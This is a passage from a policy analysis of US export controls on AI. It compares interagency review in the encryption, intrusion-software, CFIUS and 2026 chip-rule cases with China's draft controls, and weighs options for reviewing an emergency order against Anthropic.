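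A narrower control is easier to justify. If BIS restricted only the rare American model that is clearly ahead on a dangerous ability, and this cost $100 million a year instead of $1 billion, every percentage in the table would fall by 90 percent. A control that removes 67 percent of the risk would then break even if a $100 billion disaster had a 0.15 percent chance of happening each year.

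## Does adding agencies improve export-control decisions?

Nobody has measured whether export-control decisions improve when more agencies take part. The government can't repeat a decision with different agencies and compare the results, and BIS keeps its licence files confidential. The available evidence is a few audits and some cases in which a department joined a process, joined too late, or took it over.

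Audits of export licensing mostly cover procedure. In 1999 the inspectors general of Commerce, Defense, Energy, State, Treasury and the CIA reviewed the system, four years after an order by President Clinton set up the present committees. They were broadly satisfied that a department could contest a decision and take it higher, though they recommended improvements. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that Commerce had never systematically evaluated whether its controls protected American security and economic interests. Commerce also timed only the first steps of a licence review, so its figures didn't show how much time disagreements between departments added.

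Anyone who claims that extra agencies would cause ruinous delay, or that they would produce wiser decisions, therefore has to argue from individual cases.

### Encryption and the Justice Department

Until 1996 the State Department licensed most encryption exports as munitions, and the NSA advised it on what foreigners could safely have. Companies could usually export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is the secret number that decrypts a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, used about 250 university computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The same machines would have taken up to 65,536 times as long, or about 26 years, to find a 56-bit key.

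On 15 November 1996 President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote on encryption cases in the two higher licensing committees and full membership of the lowest one, so the move favored exporters less than it appeared to. Justice includes the FBI, which wanted to be able to read the messages of suspects it was wiretapping. Clinton also declared that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government could not discuss foreign availability in court without revealing secrets. Exporters could therefore no longer win a case by showing that a foreign competitor sold a similar product.

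Under the rules Commerce issued that December, companies could export 56-bit products for up to two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the key. In 1997 Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, asked Congress for similar requirements on encryption sold inside the United States. Justice had brought a domestic policing concern into export policy and pushed for tighter controls.

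The controls loosened even though Justice had a vote throughout. In September 1998 the White House dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000, a little over three years after Clinton's order, BIS's predecessor let companies export retail products of any strength to most of the world after a technical review. It also let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government.

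Events outside the committees probably mattered more than who sat on them. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation spent less than $250,000 to build a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days. A year later researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, and at least 167 of the products used strong methods. More than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to relax the controls, and the government was defending the *Bernstein* and *Junger* lawsuits.

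When the White House announced the final loosening in September 1999, Attorney General Janet Reno publicly supported it. At the same time, the administration asked Congress for $80 million over four years to help the FBI deal with encrypted evidence in other ways. An agency with a vote can trade its support for something it wants. This may be quicker than prolonging the dispute, but it gives the agency an incentive to hold out.

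Estimates of the controls' cost varied widely. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, put lost sales in 1996 at no less than a few hundred million dollars a year. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer manufacturers, warned of losses of up to $60 billion in annual revenue by 2000. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that the economy would lose $35 billion to $96 billion over five years, or roughly $7 billion to $19 billion a year. Manufacturers had a reason to estimate high, and the Council gave only a minimum. None of these estimates included the later harm to internet security. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the deliberately weak "export" keys of the 1990s, which let attackers break into supposedly secure connections.

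No science or competition agency had a vote on encryption, but Congress had asked the Research Council for an independent study. In May 1996 its panel recommended relaxing the controls gradually and making 56-bit products easy to export. Thirteen of the 16 panellists had received classified briefings, and the panel concluded that people could debate encryption policy reasonably without the classified details. Six months later Clinton accepted part of the advice on 56-bit products but attached the key-recovery condition. The panel could not delay decisions, and in hindsight its advice was better than the policy the voting departments chose.

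### The intrusion-software rule

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Its members adopt common control lists by consensus, and each government then writes them into its own law. In December 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software", largely because European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

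The members defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then extract data or make the computer run outside instructions. They controlled the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the "technology" for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser often writes a program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and sends the browser's maker an explanation of how the program works. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher in Ohio would then need a licence to warn a company in Germany, and the deemed-export rule could stop two colleagues in California from discussing the flaw if one of them was German.

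In May 2015, BIS proposed an American version that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Google said it would have to apply for thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. BIS received more than 260 comments, almost all of them critical.

Commerce, State and Defense knew about the spyware problem but apparently did not understand how researchers share information. The Department of Homeland Security, which was responsible for helping companies defend their networks, has no seat on the licensing committees and seems to have had little influence until after the proposal ran into trouble. In December 2015, 125 members of Congress asked the White House to intervene, and in March 2016 the Commerce Secretary told industry groups that the United States would renegotiate the control on technology.

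The American delegation took outside experts to those talks, including the security researcher Katie Moussouris. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyberattack response. BIS's own rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

A few weeks of consultation in 2013 might have avoided most of this. The delay also harmed the people the control was meant to protect, because the European Union applied it from the end of 2014 while the United States had no equivalent. However, much of the delay arose because about 40 governments had to agree, and BIS could correct a purely American rule on weights much faster.

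Most of the improvement in this case came from public comment. Homeland Security officials could have warned Commerce early, but Google and independent researchers knew the details better. An agency's main advantage is that it can comment before the government has published anything or promised other countries that it will adopt a particular text.

### The committee on foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) judges whether a foreign purchase of an American business threatens national security. Its nine voting members include economic and scientific offices:

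- the Treasury, which chairs it;
- Commerce and the US Trade Representative;
- Defense, State, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security;
- the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

The Director of National Intelligence and the Labor Department take part without a vote. The Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation do not have seats.

The committee has 45 days for a review, another 45 for an investigation, and 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. If it sends the case to the President, he has 15 days to decide. The total is at most 120 days, including the President's 15, compared with 90 for an export licence application before it reaches the President.

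Actual cases can take longer. In 2023 companies filed 233 full notices, and the committee took 128 of them (55 percent) into the second stage. Companies withdrew 57 notices and refiled 43 of them, usually to restart the clock and get more time to negotiate. GAO found in 2018 that the number of transactions before the committee had risen by 55 percent over five years, while its staff had grown by 11 percent. An agency that joins export-control decisions without the staff to review cases will probably be slow.

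Presidents have blocked or undone only about ten deals since 1990, because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States usually settles its concerns by setting conditions. It might let a foreign company buy an American firm as long as Americans control the firm's customer data. Similar conditions could work for hosted models and closed weights, but not for published weights.

The committee can also deadlock. In December 2024 it told President Biden that its members could not agree on whether Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel threatened national security. Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump then ordered a new review and allowed the deal with conditions in June, eighteen months after the companies had announced it. Newspapers reported that the US Trade Representative's office saw a risk that some security departments did not, so having the trade office on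 the committee apparently made a refusal more likely.

CFIUS is good evidence that nine offices can share confidential business information and secret intelligence and still finish most cases within a few months. It is weaker evidence that they can weigh competition or civil rights against security, because Congress tells all of them to consider only national security. The Treasury can argue that a purchase is less dangerous than Defense thinks, but not that the jobs involved justify the danger. A wider review of model weights would have to weigh security against these other concerns, or else limit the new agencies to describing the effects and let someone else weigh them.

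### Treasury and the chip rule

In November 2026 Treasury took over writing an export rule. BIS released the rule, which covers chips in foreign data centres, on 15 November. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) BIS normally presents its rules as its own.

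It followed months of argument about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia's AI chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on BIS's Entity List of restricted buyers. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) quoted him as adding, "But Commerce has the pen." An Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), described him as frustrated with the delay.

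Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, give a more detailed account, based on conversations with six people who were briefed on the discussions or present for some of them. They report that President Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and again on 5 November. At the November meeting, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was the only one opposed, and warned that the restrictions would "start a trade war with China". Afterwards he offered to return with some options. Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, and did not immediately comment on the rest. The sources were anonymous and plainly hostile to Lutnick, but Bessent's public remarks support the central point that several departments wanted a restriction that Commerce did not impose.

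Commerce chairs the committee that decides on Entity List additions, with State, Defense and Energy as members. It consults Treasury "when appropriate", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. BIS's regulations allow a majority of the committee to add a company. According to S&P Global, the think tank CSIS found that BIS had added none since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. State and Defense apparently could have added a company with one more vote, but nobody outside the government knows whether anyone called a formal vote. Commerce also publishes the list, and in July the head of BIS was already facing questions about the bureau's inactivity.

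The case weakens the claim that fewer participants mean faster action. One department held up four others, and the President's repeated approval did not end the delay. An agency's vote has little effect if another department controls the agenda and the publication of the result.

Once Treasury and the National Security Council took over, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a strict rule ten days after the November meeting. Besides restricting data centres that serve Chinese companies, the rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, the data-centre restriction applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them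 would reach the threshold, while leading laboratories use tens of thousands.

Adding agencies to the rule-writing did not make the process more open. The rule took effect on 19 November, but the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. The law firm Morrison Foerster says that some of the changes were not widely expected and will greatly affect many industries. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

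It's also hard to know how much difference Treasury's involvement made. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, which might have forced Commerce to act without Treasury's help. Bessent and Lutnick are also old rivals who both wanted to run the Treasury, so another pair of secretaries might have behaved differently.

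Treasury does not always want more controls either. A few days after the rule took effect, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

### Which way a new agency pushes

In the precedents, whether a department deals with security or the economy is a poor guide to whether it favors controls. Justice tightened encryption policy because the FBI wanted access to messages. Treasury and the US Trade Representative wanted tighter controls on chips than Commerce did, although all three deal with the economy. Homeland Security, a security department, had good reason to want looser rules on sharing software flaws.

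Science officials' positions vary too. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, was friendly to open models in 2025. Uren reports that in July 2026 he accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of American models. Bessent added that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." Both men saw this as theft from American companies, and that economic complaint led them to favour restrictions.

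An agency's responsibilities predict its position better than its label as economic or scientific. The FBI gets the blame when it can't read a suspect's messages. A National Science Foundation official is more likely to hear from a biologist who has lost access to a model. The Federal Trade Commission would probably oppose a control that protected closed developers from open ones, but it might not object to an order against a single large company. People who support or oppose a wider review because they expect it to loosen controls could therefore be wrong.

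Officials can also loosen controls for economic reasons without adding an agency. In July 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China, and Lutnick connected this to a deal on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks objected that the government was using export controls as a "bargaining chip". They wrote that they "no longer have confidence" it was following the interagency process the law requires, according to The Hill. Both were senior opposition Democrats, but Lutnick's own explanation supports their description of the bargain. If officials will trade security for economic benefits anyway, a formal review would at least require someone to record what the government gives up and what it gets.

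### China's draft controls

China gives its science ministry a formal role in deciding which technologies to control. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries jointly proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. The announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Ministry of Commerce, 2026), gave the public 30 days to comment. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including in deals already under way.

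China's commerce and science ministries have revised the catalogue together since 2001. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a published interview, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that the ministries responsible for each industry had also taken part. The spokesperson added that, before publishing the draft, the ministries had asked research institutes and industry groups to assess it and had listened to major companies. If this is accurate, China consulted more widely before proposing its rule than the US Commerce Department did before sending its letter to Anthropic. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the catalogue is a general rule and the letter was an emergency order.

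The draft treats open models gently. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, set out how it would work:

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Keeps distributing technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |
| Releases a restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, almost as soon as the company applies |
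| Installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Licence required |
| Installs it in the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Lets foreigners use it through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Exports AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code | Prohibited |

Under the second row, a Chinese developer would have to apply for a licence to publish weights, whereas American law lets a developer publish them without asking BIS. Even if the licence were automatic, the government would learn of each release in advance and could later start refusing applications. The last row could matter more for dangerous models. The ministries haven't explained whether the prohibition would cover a general-purpose model that can write malicious code, and a broad reading would stop China's best open releases.

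China would regulate the transfer of a model but let foreigners use it on Chinese servers. On hosted models, this is the reverse of the position Lutnick took in June. It protects the companies' foreign sales and avoids having to check every user's nationality.

The interim system has worked quickly so far. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the draft evidently did not halt open releases.

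This leniency can't be credited to the science ministry, because the commerce ministry also wants Chinese companies to win foreign users, and open releases help them do so. The ministries don't publish their disagreements, so it is unclear whether the science ministry changed anyone's mind. The Chinese case does show that a government can include a science ministry and industry experts in the design of AI export controls and still set up a working procedure within days.

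### Four designs

Congress or the President could widen American reviews by giving additional agencies a vote, giving them a right to be consulted, requiring a published statement of a control's effects, or requiring other officials to review emergency orders afterwards. The Anthropic order, which lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026, is a useful test of each option.

Under the ordinary licensing timetable, departments would have had until 12 July to give their views, twelve days after Commerce lifted the order. Officials could instead hold an emergency vote by telephone the same evening, but more votes might not have changed the result. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, so Defense would presumably have voted for it. If the Federal Trade Commission, the Civil Rights Division and the National Science Foundation had joined the usual four departments on a committee of seven,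 the four could still have imposed the order by voting together. The new members would decide the outcome only when the four disagreed. All seven also answer to the President, who could settle the matter before a vote.

A vote would at least have forced State, Defense and Energy to take a position. The Megaspeed dispute suggests that Congress would also need to say what happens after the vote. For example, it could require Commerce to publish a decision within ten days or let the National Security Council publish it.

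A right to be consulted could require Commerce to send a draft letter to a fixed list of agencies and give them 48 hours to reply. Under that rule, the agencies would have had until the evening of Sunday 14 June. The Civil Rights Division could have asked why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Homeland Security could have pointed out that the organisations using Mythos 5 were defending important software. Commerce exempted both groups two weeks later, so these objections might well have succeeded earlier.

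Waiting 48 hours would have been risky if attackers were already using the bypass. If leaving a model on for two days would do more harm than switching it off, Commerce should send the letter first but still consult the other agencies afterwards. Suppose they had a 25 percent chance of winning those exemptions on the second day instead of the fourteenth. Consulting them after the letter would have given defenders an average of three more days of access (0.25 × 12), without leaving the bypass open any longer.

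Commerce could still ignore the advice. Congress could make this harder by requiring Commerce to answer each objection in writing, just as BIS already requires a department that wants to deny a licence to give its reasons.

Commerce would have to publish an impact statement saying what danger it was responding to, whether other models posed the same danger, who would lose access, and why a narrower order would not be enough. It could put intelligence in a classified annex. The Export Administration Act of 1979 is a precedent, since it required the President to report to Congress on similar questions before imposing controls for foreign policy reasons.

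Under a seven-day deadline, the statement on Anthropic would have been due on 19 June, the day after four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions on much the same subjects. To answer the question about other models, Commerce's testing centre would have had to run Amazon's prompts on them, as Anthropic later did. If the centre had got the same results within those seven days, Commerce would have had to explain why it was restricting only one company.

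Officials can still write a statement to justify a decision they have already made. Courts can rarely review export controls, so a thin or evasive statement would mostly cause embarrassment. But a statement would give Congress and outside researchers specific claims to check.

**Later review.** The 60-day limit in Representative McCaul's proposed amendment would not have shortened the Anthropic order, which ended six weeks before that limit would have expired on 11 August. A 14-day limit would have expired on 26 June, the day Commerce eased the order. A seven-day limit would have forced a decision on 19 June.

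Congress could let Commerce impose an export control alone for seven days, then require the agreement of State, Defense and Energy to continue the control. Wiretap law has a similar deadline. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent at once, but must apply to a special court within seven days. Congress would also need to treat a new letter about the same model as a renewal. Otherwise, Commerce could avoid seeking the other agencies' agreement by issuing a new letter every week.

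The company could take part in that review. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that the government had to show a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence against its purchase of some wind farms and let it respond. A similar right would have let Anthropic's engineers see any unclassified findings about the bypass and dispute how serious it was in front of a group that hadn't yet taken a position.

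| Design | When it would have affected the June order | Most likely gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | The same evening, or by 12 July on the ordinary timetable | Other departments must take a position | Security agencies could still impose the same order |
| Consultation | 14 June | Earlier exemptions for defenders and foreign staff | Commerce can ignore the advice |
| Impact statement | 19 June | Tests of competing models | Officials may write it to defend their decision |
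| Later review after 7 days | 19 June | The order ends unless others agree to continue it | Commerce could send a new letter |
| Later review after 60 days | 11 August | None, because the order had already ended | Too slow for a short order |

These designs can be combined. Commerce could send an urgent letter on its own, consult within two days, and publish a statement within seven. It would then need other departments' agreement to renew the letter. The Federal Trade Commission and the science agencies would contribute to the statement but not vote on the renewal, which would avoid most of the problems of extra votes.

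For a planned release of open weights, officials should instead consult everyone and write the statement before they decide, because they have time to do so. If a developer used the full 30 days that the June executive order allows for voluntary testing, agencies could comment in the first 10 days, leaving Commerce 20 days to test the model and reply.

A refusal would still be worth reviewing later. Commerce could let each refusal lapse after 90 days unless officials had compared the model again with the best foreign one. The result of that comparison could easily change in that time at the pace of 2026, when Moonshot went from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro in just over three months.
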